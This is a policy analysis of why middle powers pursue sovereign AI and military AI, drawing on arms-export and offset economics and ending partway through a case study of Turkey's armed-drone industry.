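# Competitive pressure on mid-sized states to build national AI capabilities

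## Middle powers and the fear of falling behind in AI

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments across the world have begun to pay for their own artificial intelligence (AI), including data centres, national language models and military software. The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin, and few other governments expect to overtake them. Those governments more often tell voters that their country must not fall behind. Ministers use that argument to justify very different purchases, from a supercomputer for university researchers to a drone that picks its own targets. The argument also affects how strictly governments regulate AI systems and whom they allow to buy or download them.

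Diplomats and AI researchers both call these states middle powers, but they do not mean the same thing by it.

### Two meanings of "middle power"

The term "middle power" became prominent in diplomacy in the 1940s. During the negotiations that created the United Nations, Canadian officials argued that states able to contribute to peace and economic stability deserved more standing than the weakest ones. Canada and Australia did not win the Security Council representation they wanted, but the term remained in use. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, trace four definitions that scholars have used since. The functional definition is based on a state's role in international institutions, and the hierarchical definition on its rank in economic size or military strength. Under the behavioural definition, which dates from 1993 and is still the most popular, a middle power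 is a state that works through multilateral bodies and builds coalitions. Under the identity definition, a state is a middle power if its government says it is.

None of these definitions sorts states very well. Canada and Australia usually come between 8th and 15th in lists of economic or military size, well above the middle of some 195 states, and scholars have mostly left out Russia, Brazil and Iran, which rank close by. Robertson and Carr compared the conduct of six states that call themselves middle powers (Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico), found that the theory no longer helps to distinguish or interpret them, and advised scholars to retire the term. Even Higgott (2026), who co-wrote the behavioural definition, writes that the picture of middle powers as "good international citizens" was always overstated and is now outdated, because these states hedge between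 Washington and Beijing issue by issue. Harvard's Belfer Center defines a middle power as a state that stands between the United States and China without full formal commitment to either. Read strictly, that would exclude treaty allies such as Japan.

AI researchers use the term more narrowly. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them. They count a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold taken from California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere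 in Toronto both train general-purpose models, though outside estimates put both companies below the threshold. Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, limits the term to the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

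The relative definition of a frontier model is safer than a fixed number of operations, which is easy to check but becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Together, the diplomatic and AI senses of the term define a middle power as a state with significant industrial and diplomatic weight that hosts no developer at the AI frontier, which in practice means a state outside the United States and China. Good conduct is not part of the definition. Turkey, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) qualify on the same terms as Canada and Sweden, and whether any of them strengthens or loosens safety rules remains an open question.

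### Where these states stand

Governments call much of this spending "sovereign AI", a term for a state's control over some or all of the chips, data centres, models and data it relies on for AI. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, defines it more loosely as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests.

The best count of such projects comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that published an index of them in April 2026. Under its method note, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a government must contribute something material, such as money, land or computing time, and state a national interest that the project serves. The project must also involve real AI infrastructure, models or data. The minimum size is low, at 2 million dollars of public money for infrastructure and 250,000 dollars for a model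 or dataset. In Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, put the April total at 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. CNAS's August update, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), counted 184 projects in 67 countries through the end of June, though 40 percent of those countries were backing just one.

Investment is far more concentrated among countries than projects are. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for roughly 90 percent. Outside that group, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. CNAS combines announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so a government that announces large plans early will rank high. But only an enormous error in the totals would change the overall pattern.

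Computing power is even more concentrated. CNAS reports that 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, based on a June 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) splits the figure into 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. All other countries share the remaining tenth, and current spending gives no reason to expect them to catch up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares the European Union's plan for up to seven large computing centres, worth about 30 billion euros if private investors contribute as planned, with the more than 700 billion dollars that five American companies expect to invest in 2026 alone.

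Most "sovereign" projects also depend on foreign technology. More than three-fifths of those in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent in April to 37 percent in the August update, but that figure probably overstates how many projects are independent of foreign technology. For example, the index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a language model that a consortium led by SK Telecom built for the South Korean government's programme, but SK Telecom trained it on more than a thousand Nvidia processors.

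The projects still have some value. Nvidia processors that have already been delivered will keep working if Washington later stops sales, whereas an American company can switch off a model it hosts within hours. A government that replaces rented models with imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers, but a cut-off would take longer to hurt it.

### Four claims inside one slogan

"We must not fall behind" contains at least four separate claims, and a country could have good grounds for only one of them.

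The most common fear is about growth. President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea expressed an extreme form of it in November 2025, when he presented the next year's budget to parliament. Lee said that a day's delay put a country a month behind in the industrial era and a year behind in the information era, but "in the AI era, being a day late means falling a generation behind". He asked for 10.1 trillion won for AI, more than three times the previous year's sum, according to the full text in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. The underlying argument is that firms that adopt AI early become more productive, reinvest the gains and pull further ahead. That may well be right, but it is an argument for using AI early, which a country can do with models that someone else trained. Chatham House found growth among the stated aims of Vietnam, Japan, Canada and Germany as well. Japan's reasoning rests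 partly on a shrinking workforce, though effective automation from abroad would also help factories that are short of workers.

Armed forces warn of military inferiority if they fall behind in AI. Sébastien Lecornu, as French armed forces minister, said that either the French army makes its mark in AI now or "elle décroche" (it falls behind), a line that a speaker on the Assemblée nationale's defence committee later adopted. Lecornu's warning could refer to two different problems. An army that falls behind an enemy may lose battles, while one that falls behind its allies loses influence and export orders.

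Middle powers also fear depending on a foreign supplier that can cut off access. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that AI raised a question of sovereignty, and later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage". In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), said in *Davos 2026* that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. Such a loss of access occurred five months later, when a US export control (a legal requirement to get government permission before providing goods, software or services to foreigners) led the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Carney said that weekend, "It is never a good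 idea to have one option." Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) adds that he blamed nobody for the episode and concluded that Canada should "build out and diversify".

This claim has the strongest evidence of the four, since what people feared has happened. It directly supports having a second supplier, and a national model is one way to get that, though usually an expensive one. The claim also tends to draw attention away from the dangers of the models themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, observes that governments outside the two leading countries mostly read the withdrawal as proof of an American "kill switch". They paid much less attention to whether the models were dangerous, the ostensible reason for the order.

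The last claim is that a skilled industry cannot be rebuilt once it is gone. Engineers leave, suppliers close, and nobody remains to train the next generation. Arms makers in small countries have argued this for decades, and their governments have used exports and offsets (compensation that an arms buyer demands from a foreign seller, such as local production) to keep the skills at home. In AI policy, the claim is broader. Brookings describes middle powers as "at high risk of falling irretrievably behind" and warns that American and Chinese platforms may become too deeply embedded to dislodge. But that problem is locked-in customers rather than lost skills, and it calls for a different remedy. Lee came closer to the argument about skills when attacking the previous government for cutting research budgets and wasting "precious time". Yet Lee concluded that South Korea must speed up and catch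 the leaders, which is possible only if lost ground can be recovered.

The evidence so far fits Lee's optimism about the lower levels of the technology and Brookings' pessimism about the top. By June 2026, CNAS had counted 21 government-backed projects to train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, so late entry is clearly possible. But all of the resulting models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the numerical weights that a model learns in training, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

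### The security dilemma

Unlike most of the other fears, the fear of military inferiority can come true because a state acts on it. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. It can arise even when no state wants a war. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive, feels less safe and arms in turn, which confirms the first state's original fear.

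The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a textbook example. Britain imported much of its food and regarded a dominant fleet as a condition of survival. German planners saw this fleet as a threat to their country's trade and colonies, and from 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to counter it. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every existing battleship, including Britain's own. Germany began building ships of the same type, and in 1909 the British government agreed to order eight in a single year. Both countries spent heavily and neither felt safer. Historians still argue about how much of the German programme came from fear and how much from prestige and domestic politics, which shows how hard it is to infer a state's motives from its weapons programme.

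Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Military AI seems to meet the second condition. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, and the difference can lie in software that neighbours cannot inspect. Rivals therefore cannot easily check a government's promise to keep a human in control, and they have reason to plan for the worse case.

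The dilemma does not apply to everything governments call sovereign AI. Indonesia's neighbours lose nothing when Indonesian developers train a language model on local languages. Duplicate national projects do waste money, and Carney said at Davos that a "world of fortresses will be poorer, more fragile and less sustainable". But governments can reduce that waste by sharing costs, and it does not push anyone towards war.

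### Frontier models, adoption and weapons

So far "AI" has referred to at least three different efforts, which officials often treat as one: training frontier models, building autonomous weapons, and getting firms, hospitals and ministries to use AI widely.

Almost no middle power can train a frontier AI model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the cost of the leading models has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continues, a government that could just afford a frontier model today would need 8 to 43 times the budget in three years. They distinguish training such models from the kinds of control that smaller states can have: running models on their own machines, deciding where to deploy them, and governing the data. Chatham House's survey of national strategies found that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier.

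Adopting AI is cheaper than developing it, and some analysts think adoption offers the greater benefit. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. CSET similarly argues that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for a country behind the frontier. But an economy that quickly builds itself around foreign models has more to lose if it is cut off, though how much more depends on what it uses them for. Many tasks don't need the best model available. Swiss institutions trained the Apertus model from scratch, and although it is well below the frontier, the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, it does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. Governments can also start from an open-weight model,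 whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run, and most do. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose what they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama family.

An autonomous weapon needs an airframe or a vehicle, sensors, and recognition software small enough to run on board. A competent mid-sized arms industry can supply all of these without a frontier model or a digitised economy. So a country that is far behind in large language models can still be well ahead in armed drones.

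Governments nevertheless announce them together. The French Ministère des Armées describes one event at which the minister put 15 million euros into a defence institute at the École polytechnique and launched a programme for autonomous robots that operate in packs, while the ministry's AI agency signed a memorandum with Mistral. The ministry presented the package as a step towards French leadership of AI in Europe. Lee's budget speech similarly covered AI in factories, Nvidia processors and an "elite smart force".

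Bundling these undertakings matters for safety because almost entirely different rules apply to each. General-purpose models face testing requirements, everyday uses fall under product and privacy law, and autonomous weapons are the subject of UN talks. If a minister treats them all as a single race, an argument about lost growth can become a reason to resist limits on weapons, and an argument about the army's needs can become a reason to regulate a language-model company less strictly.

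### Telling industrial competition from threat and prestige

Ministers' statements are poor evidence of motive, because a minister who wants a budget will offer every reason that might win a vote. The CNAS index includes a project if the government states a security, economic or cultural purpose, so it shows how much governments are doing but very little about why. A government's choices are better evidence when its possible motives would lead to different policies.

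| What to look at | If industrial competition drives the decision | If a military threat does | If prestige does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What came just before | A lost contract, a rival's subsidy, a factory short of orders | An attack, or a neighbour's new weapon | A summit, a ranking, another country's announcement |
| A better foreign system is for sale | The government refuses it, or demands local work in return | The government buys it to save time | The government refuses it, or rebrands it as national |
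| Who gets the product first | Export customers, sometimes before the home forces | The home forces | Nobody in particular; officials show it off |
| The threat recedes | Spending continues and sales staff look abroad | Spending falls | Spending lasts as long as the publicity |

The choice between a foreign and a home-made system is probably the most informative of these, but a government that fears a cut-off will also turn down a better import, for reasons that have little to do with jobs. One way to separate this fear from a wish to protect local industry is to check whether the home-made system still depends on the foreign supplier. If its maker must keep buying parts from the same country, protection of local industry explains the choice better than security of supply does. Export figures are also ambiguous, because selling abroad may be the whole purpose of a programme or a way for a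 frightened country to pay for weapons it would have built anyway. The order of events helps to distinguish these cases, as does whether the government ever holds back a sale that its own forces oppose.

Prestige is the explanation people most often forget. In *Ordre du jour*, Lecornu (2024) announced the French defence AI agency. The minister compared it to the atomic energy commission of 1945 and said France could become one of the three great nations in command of the technology. Lee wants South Korea in the top three as well. The United States and China already occupy two of those places, so France and South Korea cannot both succeed, and the target has no obvious connection to either country's military or economic needs. Lee also appeals to prestige in arguing for military self-reliance, although a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour would seem to be reason enough. In the budget speech,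 Lee pointed out that South Korea spends 1.4 times North Korea's entire annual output on defence, and went on to call relying on nobody else "a matter of national pride".

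## Why small arms industries depend on exports and offsets

Designing an aircraft costs the same whether the air force orders 50 or 500, so a small state that makes its own weapons pays far more for each one than a large state would for an identical one. Small producers usually export to spread the design cost over more units. Foreign buyers know how badly these producers need the sales, and many demand factories, technology or investment in return.

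### How exports lower the price at home

Suppose a country spends $2 billion developing a fighter aircraft, and each aircraft costs $40 million to build. If its own air force orders 50, development adds $40 million to each one, bringing the average cost to $80 million. If foreign customers order another 150, the $2 billion is spread over 200 aircraft and adds only $10 million to each, so the average cost falls to $50 million. The average cost is c + F/n, where c is the cost of building one aircraft, F is the cost of development, and n is the number built.

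| Home orders | Exports | Development cost per aircraft | Total cost per aircraft | Exports as a share of sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | $40.0 million | $80.0 million | 0% |
| 50 | 84 | $14.9 million | $54.9 million | 63% |
| 50 | 150 | $10.0 million | $50.0 million | 75% |
| 500 | 0 | $4.0 million | $44.0 million | 0% |
| 500 | 150 | $3.1 million | $43.1 million | 23% |

A country with 500 home orders pays only $44 million per aircraft before any exports, and exporting 150 would lower that by less than $1 million. The same exports would save the small country $30 million per aircraft. If a comparable foreign aircraft sells for $55 million, the small country needs to export 84 aircraft before its own design becomes cheaper. Its export dependence, the share of sales that must come from abroad for the industry to survive, is then 63 percent.

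In real programmes, exports help even more than the formula suggests, because workers get faster with practice and the cost of building each aircraft also falls as output grows. But fitting the radios and missiles that foreign customers want adds costs, as do sales campaigns. Even with exports, the basic problem remains. Matthews and Maharani wrote in *Beyond the RMA* (2008) that small countries have neither the size to justify very expensive military research nor the long production runs to recover its cost, and that their arms industries struggle to survive.

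This arithmetic gives the government a direct interest in approving sales. With 150 exports at $50 million each, it pays $2.5 billion for its own 50 aircraft instead of $4 billion, because foreign customers cover $1.5 billion of the development costs. Suppose a customer that has ordered 30 aircraft then goes to war with a neighbour. If the other customers have fixed-price contracts and the home government refuses the export licence, it must cover the resulting $300 million shortfall in the development budget itself. Refusal gives up future income, so the usual advice to ignore money already spent does not help.

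Preserving the workforce is another reason to approve exports. A factory might build 50 aircraft in a few years, and the air force may not want a new type for another 20 years. Exports keep engineers and suppliers busy in between. A company with an idle production line would accept almost any price above the $40 million it costs to build one more aircraft, even if the sale contributed little to development costs.

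This does not prove that governments with small industries approve more dangerous sales, since they can refuse and pay the difference, and some do. But each refusal costs a small producer more, relative to its budget, than it would cost a large one. Advocates of American arms exports also argue from scale. CSIS's *An Economic Overview of U.S. Arms Sales* lists lower unit costs and a more resilient industry among the benefits they cite, along with political influence and forces that can operate together. Critics reply that the sales spread technology to rivals and fuel conflict. Because the United States already produces in large volumes, the savings from exports are usually modest, and it can more easily afford to refuse a sale.

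### Tiers of arms producers

Scholars rank arms producers in tiers but disagree about where to draw the lines. In *Arms and the State*, Krause (1992) distinguished three tiers by states' production base, military research and dependence on exports. The United States and the Soviet Union formed the first tier. The second consisted mainly of European states that could design advanced weapons but had smaller home markets. The third consisted of latecomers that mostly copied or assembled other countries' designs. In the chapter on these latecomers, *Dependent production and exports in the third tier*, Krause argued that they make arms to escape their subordinate position in the world arms market, but that small scale and late entry prevent most of them from succeeding.

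Richard Bitzinger, a specialist in Asian arms industries, later widened the second tier and divided it into three groups: advanced economies that make a limited range of modern weapons, such as Japan; newly industrialised economies with modest but growing arms industries, including South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Indonesia; and large rising powers whose industries are broad but still lack some important abilities. He found that most second-tier producers had failed to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, despite decades of talk about self-sufficiency, and expected many to become suppliers to a few giant firms at the centre of the industry.

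Matthews and Maharani ranked states by defence spending, placing those that spent more than $20 billion a year in the first tier and those that spent less than $10 billion in the third. They admitted that this was arbitrary. India ranked in the first tier and Sweden in the third, although Sweden exported nearly 50 times as much weaponry between 2002 and 2006 on about a quarter of India's defence budget. Rankings by technical ability are more useful for judging which states could build and sell an autonomous weapon.

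Export dependence is probably greatest in the middle of these rankings. The largest producers can rely mostly on domestic orders, and the weakest make little that foreigners want to buy. Mid-ranked states can design competitive weapons but can't buy enough of them to sustain production without exports.

*Beyond survival …* (Matthews, 2025) describes the resulting choice as a trilemma between autonomy, dependence and efficiency. A government that wants autonomy must make weapons at home that it could buy more cheaply abroad. One that wants efficiency can import finished weapons, but then depends on the supplier for spare parts and for permission to use or resell them. Exports make home production cheaper, but they also create a new dependence. A factory that needs foreign orders to survive is exposed to its customers' budgets and politics, so a government that has escaped an American veto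 over its weapons may still have to avoid offending its largest customer.

Matthews and Maharani set out four responses. A state can give up a capability, as New Zealand did with its combat aircraft, or buy finished weapons, which is usually quick and cheap. It can try to build a fully independent industry, which they thought was no longer practical for most countries. Or it can use offsets on its arms purchases to obtain technology in stages, which they considered the most realistic choice for a small country that wants any arms industry.

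Governments keep trying to build and sustain national arms industries, although *Defence Industry Policies of Small and Medium Powers* describes the prospects for new and existing ones as increasingly poor because development costs are rising, weapons are getting more complex and competition is growing. Matthews is more hopeful and concludes from a set of case studies that small and medium powers can survive and even prosper. But such case studies tend to look encouraging because countries that gave up their arms industries are less likely to be included.

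### Direct offsets, indirect offsets and multipliers

An offset agreement normally sets a percentage of the export contract, the forms of compensation, a deadline and any penalties for falling short, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011), which collects data on offsets for the US Commerce Department.

Direct offsets concern the weapon being bought. Local firms may assemble it, make parts under licence or learn to maintain it, and the seller may hand over designs or production methods. Indirect offsets can be almost anything else. *Offset in a Post-Brexit World* (Matthews and Anicetti, 2022) mentions fish farms, pharmaceutical production and university education. Malaysia has negotiated doctoral places in Britain for its students. Indirect offsets may also support the buyer's arms industry, if the work is unrelated to the weapon in the contract.

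According to *Blissfully Blind* (Goodman 2024), a report for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, most buyers demand offsets worth between 30 and 100 percent of the contract. Those percentages overstate what sellers spend, because many governments use multipliers to reward the projects they want most. With a multiplier of five, a company that invests $1 million receives credit for $5 million. Some multipliers reach ten or more.

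If a customer buys 40 of the fighter aircraft in the example above at $50 million each, the contract is worth $2 billion. With a quota of 50 percent, the seller owes $1 billion in offset credit. If the customer grants a multiplier of five for cash invested in local companies, the seller can meet that obligation by investing $200 million. With a multiplier of ten, $100 million is enough. The minister can announce that half the money is coming back to the country, although the actual investment is only a tenth or a twentieth of the contract.

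Even $200 million is a lot for a small producer. The 40 aircraft were supposed to contribute $400 million to development, and half of that is lost if the investment earns nothing. The seller can recover the money by raising the price about $5.6 million per aircraft, but then the customer pays for its own offset. The increase is more than the $5 million lost per aircraft because a higher price also raises the offset obligation.

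Goodman argues that companies normally add the expected cost of offsets to the contract price, and often hide it. A former director of the Emirati offset programme complained that companies charge offset fees even to countries that ask for no offsets. It is hard to prove that any single deal includes such a fee. Austria's defence ministry accused the Eurofighter consortium of illegally adding 10 percent to the price of 15 fighters to cover offsets. The companies denied it, and an Austrian court threw out the case in 2020.

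### Why buyers ask and sellers agree

Buyers hope offsets will bring jobs, technology and a local industry that will keep working if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Offsets also deflect criticism at home when a government gives a large contract to a foreign company, as Army Technology points out. They can even decide who wins the contract. Matthews and Anicetti report that Turkey gave offsets a 40 percent weight when comparing bids.

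Sellers would mostly prefer to avoid offsets, which disrupt their existing supply chains and may train a future competitor. But a company that refuses will probably lose the order to one that agrees, and several large American contractors have told the Bureau of Industry and Security that offsets are usually necessary to make a sale. Matthews and Anicetti argue that the buyer's leverage comes from the size of the order. Many people attribute it to the glut of weapons after the Cold War, but they note that Britain, Saudi Arabia and South Korea all negotiated major offsets before the Cold War ended. This leverage is a problem for a mid-sized producer because one large foreign order may decide whether its production line stays open.

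Exporting governments differ in how involved they are in offsets. Since 1990, US policy has barred federal agencies from encouraging offsets or committing American companies to them, though companies may still offer their own. Britain was more involved in Al Yamamah, its large arms deal with Saudi Arabia. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Internationalization in the arms trade*, the defence ministry's head of export services chaired the committee that oversaw the offsets. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, finds that governments strongly support cross-border arms production wherever they worry that an important industry may not survive, citing South Korea and the United States as examples.

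The European Commission regarded offsets as anti-competitive, and a 2009 EU directive on defence procurement made indirect offsets unlawful and regulated direct ones more strictly. At least 20 member states missed the 2011 deadline for adopting it. By 2014 all had formally complied, but a treaty exemption for essential security interests let them avoid its rules. Poland used the exemption to buy F-35 fighters, citing the need to protect itself from Russia. Europe's share of the offsets that American companies agreed to was 36 percent in 2018, the same as in 2010.

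Poland's fear of Russia was genuine, so the exemption was not simply an excuse. The way governments set their demands is more suspicious. The treaty allows only measures that protect essential security, but Matthews and Anicetti report that member states still asked for a fixed percentage of the contract, typically around 30 percent. A government worried about a particular weakness would ask for a repair workshop or an ammunition plant, and the value of what it needed would probably not come to 30 percent of the price every time.

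### What the American figures show

The best public data come from the United States, where companies must report offset agreements worth more than $5 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements*, 2026). The totals vary widely from year to year because a few large deals dominate. The bureau's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2013) recorded 43 new agreements in 2012, worth $10.1 billion. For 2015 the bureau recorded 38, worth $3.1 billion. The promised offsets equaled about 40 percent of the contracts' value in both years, and nearly 60 percent in 2014.

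Companies reported new offset agreements worth only $1.41 billion for 2021. In its May 2023 report, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the low value partly to the pandemic. The bureau's *Offsets in Defense Trade* website lists only one later report, from May 2024.

Goodman thinks the figure for 2021 is far too low. Goodman estimates that obligations for that fiscal year came to between $26.1 billion and $34.5 billion in the main government-to-government programme alone, based on each buyer's quota and the value of proposed sales. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because proposed sales can shrink, take years to sign or never happen, so the estimate is probably too high for any one year. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by timing alone, and some companies are probably not reporting everything.

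About a third of the offset work that American companies reported carrying out in 2021 was direct, and two-thirds was indirect. Technology transfer is one of nine categories in the bureau's reports, but the largest in 2021 was investment, at $2.1 billion. Investment can mean working capital for a local company or the expansion of an American company's own subsidiary. Either might create jobs without necessarily teaching anyone to design a weapon.

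### Jobs, costs and lasting skills

Economists who have reviewed the evidence on offsets are mostly unimpressed. Brauer and Dunne (2005), in *Arms Trade Offsets and Development*, found virtually no case in which offsets had brought a country's economy a clear net benefit. Purchases with offsets generally cost more than buying the same weapons off the shelf and created few new or lasting jobs. With very few exceptions, they also transferred no significant technology, even within the arms industry. A later review by Brauer and Dunne, *Arms Trade Offsets*, reached the same conclusion in nearly the same words, so the two should count as one body of evidence.

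The finding about technology is the most damaging for governments that want an arms industry for security reasons. They could reasonably accept higher prices and few jobs in exchange for the ability to repair and replace their weapons in a war, but if they rarely receive the technology, they do not gain that ability either.

Matthews and Maharani are more positive. They accept that small countries often expect too much, but argue that offsets can work when a government also funds research, specialises in a narrow field and supports its companies for many years. They cite the exports of the Netherlands, Sweden, Israel and Switzerland as proof that such niches exist. These exports are weak evidence for offsets in particular, because three of the four countries also appear in the paper's list of the world's ten most competitive economies, and engineering skills and well-funded research could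 explain both their exports and their competitiveness.

India is a better test, because it had plenty of offsets and licensed production but less of the rest. For decades its factories built Soviet and then Russian weapons under licence. Matthews and Maharani found that India could make those weapons but still needed foreign suppliers for the next generation. Between 2002 and 2006 it was the world's second-largest arms importer and exported only about $41 million of arms. Its exports have since grown, most visibly through the BrahMos cruise missile, which it developed jointly with Russia. Joint development gives engineers practice in making design decisions, which licensed production does not.

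Matthews and Anicetti warn that many offsets will achieve nothing in countries without absorptive capacity, meaning the engineers, research institutes and suppliers needed to make use of foreign technology. The countries that most need outside help have the least of this capacity, so they are the least able to benefit.

Politics can also divert the money. According to Goodman, during Poland's negotiations for F-16 fighters, the offices of the president and prime minister pushed for favourite projects and for benefits to their own political districts. Secrecy makes such choices hard to challenge. Transparency International reviewed 14 American security partners and found that nearly all disclosed very little about their offsets. Secrecy also makes the academic evidence less certain, because researchers can't easily study deals whose terms are hidden. But governments and companies have the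 most reason to publicise successful projects, so they are unlikely to be keeping many of them secret.

### How a customer becomes an exporter

A country that moves from buying weapons to exporting them usually starts with assembly. Its government buys a foreign weapon on condition that local workers assemble it from imported kits. The workers later make simple parts under licence, then larger components. Meanwhile, the government funds research, and a local company joins a foreign one as a junior partner on a new design. If all goes well, the local company eventually leads its own project.

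By then the country has a factory, skilled workers and too few domestic orders to keep them busy, so it needs exports for the same reasons the original seller did. A licence usually lets the original seller's government block sales to third countries, which gives the new producer a commercial reason to replace licensed parts with its own. Once it has done so, another government can approve arms sales independently and has a financial interest in approving them. An offset agreed to sell 40 aircraft can therefore lead to sales that the original seller would have refused.

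South Korea and Turkey have both followed most of this route. Capital Riesgo's *Unlocking true defense industry autonomy for developing nations* notes that they joined the world's 20 largest arms exporters in a relatively short time, while other countries remained assemblers that own little of the technology. South Korea developed its T-50 training jet with help from the American company Lockheed Martin and now exports it. Indonesia has followed part of the route, gaining the capacity to build military transport aircraft through a deal with Airbus.

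These cases are rare. More than 100 countries have formal offset policies, and very few have become significant exporters of weapons they designed themselves. There seems to be no systematic count, but Brauer and Dunne likewise find "very few exceptions", and Krause describes frustrated latecomers. Sellers have strong reasons to hold back their newest technology, and most buyers order too few weapons to sustain a factory. Even where a country succeeded, offsets may not have been the main reason. South Korea, for example, faced a dangerous neighbour and had a strong civilian industry, and might well have built up its arms makers without offsets.

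Offset programmes can spread weapons widely even if most of them fail and waste money, because one successful new exporter can supply dozens of countries.

### What carries over to AI

Training a large AI model is like developing an aircraft in that most of the money is spent before the first customer pays. The necessary specialists are also scarce, and they leave if there is no next project. So a national AI company with a small home market has a strong reason to look for users abroad, and its government has a reason to let it.

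In the aircraft example, exports could not bring the average cost below $40 million, because building each aircraft costs that much. An additional copy of a trained AI model costs almost nothing, although running it for a customer takes chips and electricity. Suppose two companies each spend $500 million on a model. One with 5 million users must recover $100 from each, while one with 500 million users needs only $1 from each. The small aircraft producer without exports had average costs less than twice those of its larger rival. A small market can be a far greater disadvantage in software, and a few foreign contracts will not make up for it.

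Development costs also recur much sooner for AI models than for weapons. Air forces fly some aircraft designs for 40 years, whereas a leading AI model may be outdated within a year. A government that pays for a national model therefore buys only a short period of independence and must expect to pay again.

Offsets have the same limit in AI as in arms. A ministry that receives a finished model can use it at once, just as an air force can fly an imported jet, but neither learns how to build the next one. A buyer that wants to learn this would have to ask the seller for the training code, the data and several years of its engineers' time.

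Exporters have less control over an open-weight model than over an aircraft. An aircraft needs spare parts and munitions, which give the seller's government some influence long after delivery, whereas no government can recall an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. A company that hosts its own model has even more control than an aircraft's seller. The case for exports in this section does not justify releasing a model's weights, because giving a model away does not by itself recover any of its development cost. Companies that release weights hope to earn money from hosting, support or the attention the release brings.

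Armed drones combine the economics of hardware and software. Every airframe, engine and warhead costs money to make, so the producer wants long production runs and foreign orders. The producer can copy the target-recognition software onto each additional drone for almost nothing, and a customer with the source code can adapt it for other weapons. An offset that includes that code may therefore spread a dangerous capability much further than an engine offset of the same value.

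## Turkey: arms embargoes and the spread of armed drones

Around 2010 Turkey tried to buy armed drones from the United States but could not get them. By 2021 it had overtaken China as the world's largest supplier of military drones, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). Turkey is therefore an obvious case for testing the claims that embargoes create new arms exporters and that refusing a sale is pointless because another supplier will make the sale.

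### What suppliers refused to sell

Turkish mistrust of foreign suppliers goes back at least to 1975, when the US Congress imposed an arms embargo that lasted three years after Turkey's invasion of Cyprus. Turkey founded Aselsan, now its main defence electronics company, that year. Three decades later, the Turkish army was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group with bases in the mountains of northern Iraq, and had only unarmed drones to help find its fighters. Turkey asked the United States for armed Predator and Reaper drones, but members of Congress objected and the sale never went through.

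A Turkish drone industry was already starting up. In 2005 Selçuk Bayraktar, an engineer whose family owns the company Baykar, showed officials a small home-made drone and told them Turkey could lead the world within a few years if the state backed the work. Baykar later developed the Bayraktar TB2, which can circle for about a day and drop small guided bombs. The army received its first six TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against the PKK by September, according to Drone Wars' country-by-country survey, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026).

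| Date | Refusal | What Turkey did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2010s | The United States does not approve armed Predators and Reapers | Armed the TB2 |
| July 2019 | The United States removes Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme after Russian S-400 air defence missiles arrive | Continued with its own fighter, the Kaan, and turned a ship meant for F-35s into a drone carrier |
| October 2019 to April 2021 | Canada suspends, partly restores and finally cancels permits for the TB2's camera turret | Fitted a turret made by Aselsan |
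| October 2020 | The Canadian owner of Rotax, the Austrian maker of the TB2's engine, stops deliveries to countries whose use of them is unclear | Put Turkish engines in some later drones |
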